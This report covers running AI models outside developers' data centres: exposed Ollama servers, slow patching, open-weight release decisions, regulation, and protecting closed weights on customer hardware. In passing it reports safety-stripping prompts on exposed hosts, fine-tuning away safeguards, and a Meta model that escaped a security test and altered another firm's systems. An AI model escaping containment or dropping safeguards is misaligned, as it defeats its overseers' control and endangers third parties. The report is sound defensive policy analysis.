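Size is the one difference that mostly favours the defender. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with eight billion parameters stored at 4 bits each therefore needs 4 GB. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits, and users compress them to 4 with some loss of quality.

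| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | What could hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A well-equipped workstation |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | About 203 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A large multi-chip server, or several smaller ones |

A running model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) mentions a copy of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, that occupied 42 GB of graphics memory, compared with the 35 GB the table gives for the weights. Part of the gap arises because common 4-bit formats store some of the numbers with more than 4 bits.

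Most people's machines can run small AI models but lack the memory for the largest, which can need about 500 GB. Few ordinary programs need nearly that much.

Copying is easier to control when a program is tied to an account or a device, whereas published model weights are plain data that work in any compatible program. Copies are also difficult to identify. Security products often recognise a file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, which changes whenever the file does. This is already a problem with phone apps. Shen and colleagues' data contained 8.8 million hashes for 2.3 million app names. Compressing or retraining a model also changes its hash, so a blocklist of known files would catch only exact copies.

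Whether a publisher can patch a flaw depends on where the flaw is. The program that runs the model, such as Ollama, is ordinary software, with ordinary flaws that its developer can patch. On 25 February 2026 Ollama released a fix for a flaw that let strangers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords for other services and other users' conversations. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, Ollama did not mark the update as urgent in its release notes, and the public record that security scanners rely on appeared only on 1 May. For those 65 days, owners could install the fix but had little reason to hurry. NewMaxx cites an estimate that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet when the flaw became public.

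Unlike a bug in ordinary software, a flaw in a model's weights has no faulty line of code to correct. If a model gives dangerous instructions when a user phrases the request as a story, the developer has to retrain the model, check that the training has not damaged something else, and publish a new file of many gigabytes. The old file continues to work after the new one is published.

Owners often have less reason to install a new safeguard in a model than a Windows patch, because the patch protects them and the safeguard often protects somebody else. The users who most want dangerous instructions have a strong reason to keep the old version. Even with Windows, a third of machines went without a patch for months, and safety fixes to model weights will probably be installed more slowly than patches for ordinary software.

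The malware clean-ups relied on a central server. Conficker and PlugX both contacted outside addresses for instructions, so defenders could take over those addresses, count the infected machines and, with PlugX, send a command back. Many legitimate programs also depend on a server, but a downloaded model can answer questions on a machine that never goes online. Its weights have no built-in address to seize and no delete command, which makes them harder to recall. An agent that uses the model may still need outside accounts or websites, whose operators can refuse it access.

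Defenders also learned how to fight Conficker and PlugX by examining their code. An analyst can often read a program's instructions and work out what it will do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, such as which domains it will contact on a given date. An AI model's weights contain no such instructions. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but they still judge its behaviour largely by running it on test prompts, which can miss behaviour that the test designers did not think to look for.

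### What internet scans show about Ollama hosts

In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys published a detailed survey of models on distributed hosts. They looked for copies of Ollama that anyone could reach online. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting.

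SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scans recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* puts about 30 per cent of the hosts in China and just over 20 per cent in the United States. Most hosts appeared intermittently, and 36 per cent appeared only once. About 23,000, or 13 per cent, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76 per cent of the observations. A defender with limited time would do well to start with this persistent group. About 5,000 hosts were highly capable and had an average uptime of 87 per cent.

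The models on these hosts were mostly small and compressed. Of the compression formats observed, 72 per cent were 4-bit and 19 per cent were 16-bit. The most common size band was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which at 4 bits means 4 to 7 GB of weights. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the top three model families by every measure the researchers used. SentinelOne warns that a flaw in one popular format or family could affect a large share of hosts at once. This concentration also gives those few developers unusual influence, because whatever they build into a model before release ends up on thousands of machines they cannot observe.

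More than 48 per cent of hosts advertised tool use, and SentinelOne considers tool-enabled hosts without access controls the most serious risk it found. Advertising tool use shows only that a model can request a tool. The scan could not establish how many hosts had a program to carry out the request, or what files and accounts that program could reach. At least 201 hosts ran standard instructions that told the model to drop its safety restrictions, and the scan may have missed others because many hosts did not reveal their instructions.

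Finding someone to contact is often difficult. Depending on the classification used, 16 to 19 per cent of hosts could not be matched to a type of network or operator, and SentinelOne treats these as effectively anonymous. Even a match may identify only an internet provider. A cloud company can switch off a customer's server, but a home internet provider has no comparable control over a program on a family's computer. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast between large platforms, which can patch and enforce rules efficiently, and the scattered remaining hosts, whose security is inconsistent.

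The study covers only hosts exposed to the internet. It excludes models that run on a laptop with Ollama's default settings, behind an office firewall, on a disconnected machine or in a different program. The 175,108 hosts are therefore not an estimate of how many machines run open-weight models. The figure could also overcount exposed machines, because home internet addresses change. Asghari and colleagues had to correct for this when studying Conficker, since a German household's address typically changed every 24 hours.

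Other counts differ widely. Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services in April 2025 through a commercial search engine for internet-connected devices. LeakIX, using its own scanner, found 12,269 without a password in February 2026. In April 2026, insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found about 25,000 with a query that had returned 1,139 in September 2025, and attributed part of the increase to better indexing by the search engine. Studies also define a host differently. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) confirms a deployment only if the program responds and there is evidence of a model, because an open network port alone proves little. Comparing counts from two different scanners is therefore almost no use for measuring a trend.

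The survey's total can still illustrate how a fix might spread. Suppose all 175,108 hosts need a fix to Ollama itself, which would leave the model files unchanged, and half of the hosts still unpatched update every 30 days. Half would be unpatched after 30 days, a quarter after 60, and one in eight, or about 21,900 hosts, after 90. The halving rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for these machines.

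If the same assumption held for 360 days, only about 43 hosts would remain unpatched, which is hard to believe. If the 9 per cent tail in Abbasi's data applied instead, about 15,800 would remain unpatched with no near-term prospect of a fix. The little direct evidence on Ollama also suggests a long tail. Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* found that only about 7 per cent of a sample of 4,400 ran the latest stable release, though older releases are not necessarily vulnerable. More tellingly, roughly 1,000 (8 per cent) of the 12,269 hosts that LeakIX found in February 2026 were still running versions with a serious flaw catalogued in 2024.

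## Deciding which models may run outside the data centre

Fixes spread slowly across distributed hosts and recalls barely reach them, so a developer has most control over a model before it leaves the data centre. Five questions make up the decision to let it leave:

1. What could the model do at worst, once someone has altered it?
2. What would that add to the models people can already get?
3. Where would it run, and who would administer the machines?
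4. Which controls would still work there?
5. Could the developer reverse the step?

The more harm an altered copy of a model could do, the more it matters where the model runs and how likely the developer is to get it back.

### Testing the altered model

Developers usually test a model as they mean to ship it, with its refusals and filters working. But someone who holds the weights can change the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Ordinary tests of prompts and answers therefore give only a lower bound on what a hostile owner could get out of it. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own weights before release. Testers train a copy on harmful material, edit its weights or interfere with its internal computations, and then measure what it can do. The gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them tends to widen with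 size, so a reassuring result from a small model is a poor guide to a larger one.

Testers should match their effort to that of the attackers they are imitating. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Recording the imitated attacker's attributes before the test makes the result easier to interpret. If two engineers fail to extract anything dangerous in a weekend, a funded team with six months could still succeed.

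Testers of open-weight models should imitate a strong team even when the worry is about amateurs, because one skilled group can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. Tse and colleagues would also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, because its users face no account checks or filters.

Some tests will be inconclusive. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. That month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A company that hosts its model can respond to such doubt with filters and monitoring, and can withdraw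 the model if they fail, but a company that plans to publish the weights has to resolve the doubt before release.

### Which steps a developer can reverse

| Step | How the developer could reverse it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for users with accounts | Close the accounts | Answers already given, and anything users built from them |
| Closed weights on a customer's hardware | Withhold the decryption key or let permission expire | Any copy that someone extracted; a disconnected site, until its permission runs out |
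| Download for approved users only | Require every recipient to delete the file | Any copy that a recipient kept or passed on |
| Public download | Remove the file from the official page | Every copy that anyone downloaded or reposted |

A developer that gives a model only to approved users at least has a list of their names and a contract to enforce. After a public download it has neither, and the copies keep working without its involvement. The developer therefore cannot reverse a public release, whereas it can release a closed model at any time.

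A developer that withholds a harmless model loses some customers and delays other people's research by some months, but it can correct the error by publishing, whereas a developer that publishes a harmful model can't correct the error. Doubt about whether a model is harmful is therefore a reason to wait, but waiting only postpones the benefits unless someone is using the time to run further tests or prepare defences.

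Placing closed weights on a customer's hardware is reversible only while the weights stay protected. A thief who extracts a usable copy can publish it, which makes the model open even though its developer never decided to release it.

### The arguments for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights first argue that users gain control over the model. In *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, Amazon (2026) explained that customers had asked for models they could run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data. Tse and colleagues add that some research on a model's internal workings is impossible without the weights. They also say that a site with sensitive records or no reliable connection can run the model locally, and that speakers of less common languages can adapt a model that its developer didn't intend for them. Security teams can examine their own software without depending on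 a few suppliers. Open weights also give smaller companies and poorer countries a way into a market that a few firms would otherwise control.

Businesses have taken up open-weight models quickly. Their share of the traffic through a service run by the software company Vercel rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent in August 2026, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). Vercel's customers are developers who want to switch easily between models, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

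Several of these benefits don't require the newest and most capable weights to be public. Customers can run closed weights privately on their own premises, and a developer can give selected researchers access to a model's internals. The head of the software company DevRev told Gillin that open-weight and frontier models (the most capable available) performed almost equally well on business tasks, which suggests that many companies would lose little if the strongest weights were released later.

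Independence from the developer is harder to replace. A bank that needs a key from the developer can lose access to its model in a commercial dispute, and researchers selected by the developer are a weaker check on the developer than researchers it did not choose.

The case for restriction is that developers lose control over models that run outside the data centre. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, lists three problems with open models: users can remove the safeguards, nobody can monitor use, and malicious people get access by default. Its author calls open models an important public good and does not support regulating them today, but sees no existing plan for the risks they will bring.

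*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. The anecdote confirms that the safeguards were gone but doesn't establish whether the instructions would have worked.

One reply is that large models are expensive to run and retrain. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Those groups can include states and organised crime, so the cost is reassuring only about lone amateurs.

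Another reply is that defenders will have better closed models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, argued in an exchange quoted in the February essay that far more capable closed systems would probably detect terrorists using an older open model. The essay responds that this assumes near-worldwide surveillance within about two years, while models that help with biological weapons are already appearing. Kokotajlo said he was not confident. The plan depends on defenders deploying their systems before attackers use theirs.

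Opponents of restriction also argue that a ban would stop only the law-abiding, since everyone else would download the weights abroad. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would ban those that fail a safety review. He points out that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and that American law applies to both. A ban would make a model less attractive to ordinary users but would do much less to stop a determined group that had already saved a copy, so a review before publication is more useful than a ban afterwards.

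### Marginal risk, from gpt-oss to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI used the idea when it decided in August 2025 to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe making gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

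The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 tied the decision to a fixed danger level, but the comparison with other open models used a baseline that rises whenever somebody publishes a better one. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to this shifting baseline and to the lack of outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Özcan and colleagues also note that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared. OpenAI's assessment assumed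 that people would remove the safeguards, so these versions undermine it less than they might seem to.

Suppose developers accept any release that scores no more than 5 per cent above the best open model on a test of dangerous skills. If ten successive open releases each reach that limit, the baseline score rises by 63 per cent without any release breaking the rule. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed threshold.

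The choice of baseline can distort the assessment of even a single release. A hosted model with the same test score is less available to an attacker than open weights would be, because its provider can screen requests and close accounts. Including the hosted model in the baseline therefore understates what open weights would add.

Z.AI faced this problem when it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.AI's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds flaws, just above the closed models Claude Fable 5 (83.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6). It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model exploits flaws, up from its predecessor's 24.4 but still below both closed models.

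Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 before access widened. Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment in which, according to its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases. The experiment measures what the model can do, which answers the first of the five questions. Whether releasing the weights helped attackers much depends on how easily they could have got the same help from a hosted model.

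The verdict on a model can depend heavily on the baseline, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That is below the score of the model Moonshot could have released, but far above the 33 per cent scored by its previous model, which was already public.

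### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models indicates how much releasing a frontier model would add and how long withholding it would matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed closed models by 177 days.

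The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so a single figure can be misleading. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average at four months for the first part of 2026. Both methods compare models that companies have announced or released, and a laboratory may have reached the same level earlier with a private model.

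The gap also looks larger on tests that developers cannot train for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Amazon's figures for Ergo's competitors show a similar pattern:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public programming test | 77.9 | 75.2 |
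| Amazon's private programming test | 58.6 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 13.1 | 72.6 |

Amazon designed the private tests around its own work, so they may not reflect other uses. Still, a developer that relied on DeepSWE alone would conclude that publishing a model like Fable 5.2 added nothing, while the test of very long tasks suggests a huge difference. The gap that matters for a release is the one in the skill that could cause harm, and GLM-5.3 had no gap in finding software flaws.

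If other developers keep publishing their models, a company that withholds its best model delays public access to similar ability by about three months, by Raschka's measure. That is longer than the 43-day median patching time in Verizon's data, so the delay helps defenders somewhat, though it would not protect the organisations that patch last.

### Tiered and staged release

Staged release widens access in steps, usually starting with internal testers, then adding selected partners, then offering hosted access to everyone, and finally releasing the weights. Tiered release limits access according to the model's risk, so the weights of some models are never released. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that openness should depend on demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

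Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even for maliciously altered versions, and the developer can publish the model. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. This approach lets a developer learn from reversible steps before it takes the irreversible step of publishing, and lets defenders use the model before attackers have unrestricted copies.

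Hosted access shows the developer how people use the model with its safeguards in place, but little about what a skilled team could do with the weights. The developer can learn that only from attacks on the weights themselves.

The stages have also been short. Z.AI released weights 14 days after announcing its model, and Moonshot took 12 days. On the day hosted access began, Moonshot promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Problems found during those 12 days could have changed the outcome only if Moonshot was willing to break that promise. Z.AI did let an announced date pass, according to KIberblick. A developer that wants to act on what it learns in each stage should write down, before the first one, which results would stop the next.

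Restricting downloads works only if every recipient keeps the weights secure. If a developer gives the weights to 200 approved laboratories, one careless or dishonest employee at any of them can make the model public.

Licences add little protection against people who intend harm. IT之家 reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so a criminal running it on a rented server does not need one. Tse and colleagues also warn that restrictions often disappear when users upload modified versions under new names.

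Tiers bind only the companies that adopt them, which is their largest weakness. As Özcan and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Binary*, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Common thresholds would help, but only if someone could check that developers had applied them.

### What current rules require

The main laws in the European Union, California and New York regulate testing and disclosure. They don't forbid a developer to publish weights.

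The EU AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and downstream companies, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are open. Someone who modifies a model heavily enough can become its provider under the Act. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026.

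The computing threshold may miss capable open models. Epoch AI estimates that three of the leading open-weight models at the start of 2026 were trained with less computing than the threshold: about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.4 × 10²⁴ for GLM-4.7 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. But the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, and newer, larger models may cross the threshold.

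California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights, but developers remain free to release them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Incident reports are useful for hosted models, but the developer of an openly released model may never hear about an incident.

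China's proposed export controls depend much more on where a model runs. The draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The list is not final, but in the meantime exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

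Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the US federal government created a voluntary review that lets it examine certain models for up to 30 days before release. Officials described the framework to leading AI companies on 4 August. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's Xinhua news agency, says that the framework covers closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and excludes American open-weight models, though these might face review later if their abilities jump. 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Chinese open-weight models are exempt too. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), so outsiders know its scope only from these August press accounts.

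The exemption waives review in the riskier case, where a mistake is permanent. MacCarthy illustrates the problem with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and it is hard to see why that plan should excuse that version from testing.

Congress may change this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

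- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block individual dangerous models, but would not set binding safety standards for developers in general.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

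Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, since an order to block a model achieves little once people have copied it. Tse and colleagues consider liability unsettled when someone other than the developer has altered the model.

### Three decisions

Suppose a phone maker wants to ship a three-billion-parameter model that summarises messages. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 GB. The company trains a copy on harmful material and finds that it does no better on harmful tasks than open models that already run on any laptop. The company should assume that some owners will extract the weights from their phones, and treat them as public whatever the licence says. It can't reverse that, but the release is acceptable because it adds little to the existing risk.

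The phone maker's remaining concern is what the model can access. Prompt injection could still make the model forward private messages if the app has permission to send them, so the operating system's permissions are the main control. If a later version adds tools or new training, the company should repeat the tests, because the earlier result no longer applies to the product.

A bank may want to run a closed frontier model on its own servers so that customer data stays in-house. The bank would have no right to alter the model, but in the worst case a thief would extract the weights and remove the safeguards. The thief would then have a model about three months ahead of the best open model, and much further ahead on long tasks. Hardware protection and a key that the developer can withhold would both work on the bank's premises. The developer could not monitor prompts there, so the bank would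 have to keep and review its own logs.

Installing the model at the bank is reversible as long as the hardware keeps the weights secret and the site stays connected. The developer can reasonably agree to it if it has tested that protection against the kinds of attackers who target banks, and if permission expires unless the bank renews it. Otherwise, the developer can offer hosted access or machines in the bank's building that the supplier administers. If the developer is Chinese and the bank is abroad, China's draft could require an export licence for the local installation but not for hosted access.

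Finally, a developer wants to publish a frontier model with a trillion parameters. Once altered, it is better than any open model at writing working attacks on software, and about as good as the best hosted ones. Publishing it would let attackers use that ability without accounts, filters or logs. The 4-bit weights need 500 GB of memory, which excludes casual users but not anyone who can rent a large server. Only the controls in the weights would travel with the model, and the developer could never recall it.

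Given those answers, the developer should offer hosted access and not release the weights. It can set conditions for publishing them later: an outside team repeats the attack on the weights, the altered model stays below a fixed threshold, and software maintainers have had time to repair the flaws the model finds. If a rival publishes an equally capable model first, the developer's release would add less, but the threshold should stay the same, because developers who raise theirs to match each rival end up with the 63 per cent increase calculated above.

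## Running closed weights on a customer's hardware

A bank or ministry that must keep its data on site can now run some closed models on its own hardware. The developer then has to protect its weights on machines that it does not physically control. It relies on protected memory, a decryption key that it can withhold, and a contract.

### What customers can buy

Google Distributed Cloud brings Google's cloud software, including its Gemini models, to customers' premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. In the connected version, Google manages the software on hardware that the customer owns. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside network connection.

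For the connected version, the customer buys a specific Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips and gives Google the server's identification numbers. A Google technician then visits to install the software. According to Google Cloud, the server needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking it. If the checks stop for more than 30 minutes, the AI model shuts down until they resume.

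This product's documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and smaller model, although Sambi announced a preview of newer Flash models in April 2026. Offering an older model limits what a thief could gain.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about who maintains the server. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for buying, installing and maintaining it, while Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the hardware "Google-managed". Whoever maintains the server has a reason to open it, so a buyer should agree in writing who will do it.

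Google designed the air-gapped version to stay disconnected permanently, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Staff download the software elsewhere and carry it in on a portable drive. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform can keep data encrypted during processing on the main processor and the graphics chips.

Much of the protection also comes from the contract. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, only people who need the models to deploy or maintain the service may have access to them. The customer must keep the machines in secured rooms, restrict external drives, track who has custody of the storage and report any breach promptly. Unless Google operates the site, the customer must install each new release within 30 days of notice, which is shorter than the 43-day median for full patching in Verizon's data. When the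 subscription ends, the customer must delete every copy of the software.

The same terms let Google immediately suspend a customer's use of the models if the customer breaches the contract's security requirements. Google can't enforce a suspension remotely at a disconnected site, so it would need the customer's cooperation, its own staff on site or an expiry date already built into the software.

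With AI Factories, AWS instead runs the machines itself, so the customer has no administrator's account through which to reach the weights. The service brought Claude into customers' buildings in December 2026, and AWS offers OpenAI's models in the same way. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) adds that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic.

AI Factories still depend on outside systems and companies. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that AWS manages each one through a parent region, a group of its public data centres, and that prompts and outputs stay on site unless the customer connects other services. Cornelißen's *Claude on-premises* (2026) notes that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running the system without a network. The customer can agree with AWS on the nationality and security clearance of the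 operating staff, but AWS and Anthropic decide which models each country gets.

AWS uses Nitro v7, a combination of hardware and firmware, to keep its own staff away from customers' data, and calls the result "Zero Operator Access". Cornelißen looked for an independent check of Zero Operator Access and found none. The announcements also do not answer his legal question of how far American authorities could use the CLOUD Act, a law on data that American companies control, to demand data from a system that AWS says it cannot read.

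Operating experience is limited so far. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the Turkish bank Akbank as already using on-site Claude, but Amazon lists it only among organisations looking to do so. AWS expects installation to take three to six months once a building is ready. A customer starting from scratch in December would therefore wait until at least March 2027, though existing AI Factories could add Claude sooner.

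### From an encrypted file to a running model

The main technical protection is a trusted execution environment, which for AI is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and several can share one physical server. The server's administrator can normally read the memory of all of them, but the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The administrator can still start or stop the virtual machine, but sees only encrypted data when reading its memory.

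NVIDIA's reference design for customers' premises uses this technology. With some detail added on how attestation usually works, it runs as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site. Anyone there can copy the encrypted file, but the copy is useless without the key.
2. The customer's ordinary scheduling software starts a confidential virtual machine, which does not yet have the key.
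3. The processor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software that it has loaded. It signs this hash together with details of its own state. The graphics chip produces signed evidence that it is genuine and that its protected mode is on.
4. A key-release service checks the signatures and compares the evidence with a list of approved values. If anything fails to match, it refuses to send the key.
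5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can open it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and passes them to the graphics chip through a protected connection. Inference can then begin.

The third step is attestation. It has to cover the processor, the graphics chip and the software, because a gap in any of them can expose the weights. If the graphics chip is unprotected, for example, an administrator may be able to read the weights once they leave the processor.

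The evidence must also be fresh, or a customer could record a good report, alter the machine and send the old report again. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026, addresses this with a single-use challenge. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the machine's evidence must include this challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for the delivery, which together tie the evidence to one launch.

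The standard would let a developer write its release conditions once and use them with different suppliers. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip, so a developer that passes them all still has to test the machine on which it plans to run the model.

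### Sound machines and approved files

Attestation shows whether a machine is in an approved state. Provenance is evidence of where a file came from, how it was built and whether it has changed since. Microsoft wants the key-release service to require both, because either the machine or the file could be compromised even when the other is sound.

Suppose a hospital runs a model that looks up treatment rules in a local index. Attestation may confirm that the processor, graphics chip and inference program are as expected, but if an attacker has replaced the index with one that contains false doses, the model will still give dangerous answers. A provenance check would show that the index did not come from the approved build system. It would not catch a false dose that the hospital's own staff had entered before they built the index, because a signature proves where the index came from but not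 whether its contents are correct.

Provenance also has to cover the tools that produced the files, because a build system controlled by an attacker will issue valid provenance records for a malicious file. Microsoft therefore treats the build system as another machine to attest, and follows the chain back until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts.

Air-gapped sites need particular care because people carry the files in. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* asks customers to compare the software's checksum, a kind of hash, after the transfer, using either SHA-256 or MD5. A matching checksum shows that the file was not corrupted in transfer. It shows that the file is the approved one only if the expected value came from a trustworthy source, since someone could replace both the file and the checksum on a portable drive. Researchers have long been able to make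 two different files with the same MD5 value, so a site concerned about sabotage should use SHA-256.

Customers sometimes change a model legitimately. Google's air-gapped terms, for instance, cover Gemini models that customers have fine-tuned on their own data. A fine-tuned model will not match the original hash, so the developer has to approve the new version or define in advance which parts the customer may change. If the developer accepts whatever version it finds on the site as the new reference, it can no longer tell fine-tuning from tampering.

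### Who trusts whom in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls and what it must not receive.

| Party | What it controls | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, the virtual machine's software, conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Approved users, what data enters, what the logs keep | Readable weights, keys or the model's internals |
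| Operator of the machines | Physical hosts, firmware, storage and network | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the protection software | Attestation tools and patches | Keys in live use, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Application developer | The user-facing program and how it handles prompts | Keys or readable weights |
| Key-release authority | Approved values and the rules for releasing keys | Administration of the machines, by default |
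| End user | Their own prompts and files | The model's internals or administrative control |

On a customer's own premises, one organisation may fill several of these roles. A bank can own the data, operate the machines and write the application, and the design still protects the weights as long as the bank does not also run the key-release service. If it did, it could add an altered machine to the approved list and release the key to itself. If the developer runs the service, the weights are protected from the bank, but the developer can cut off the bank's access in a dispute. An independent key-release authority reduces both problems but adds another organisation that an attacker could compromise.

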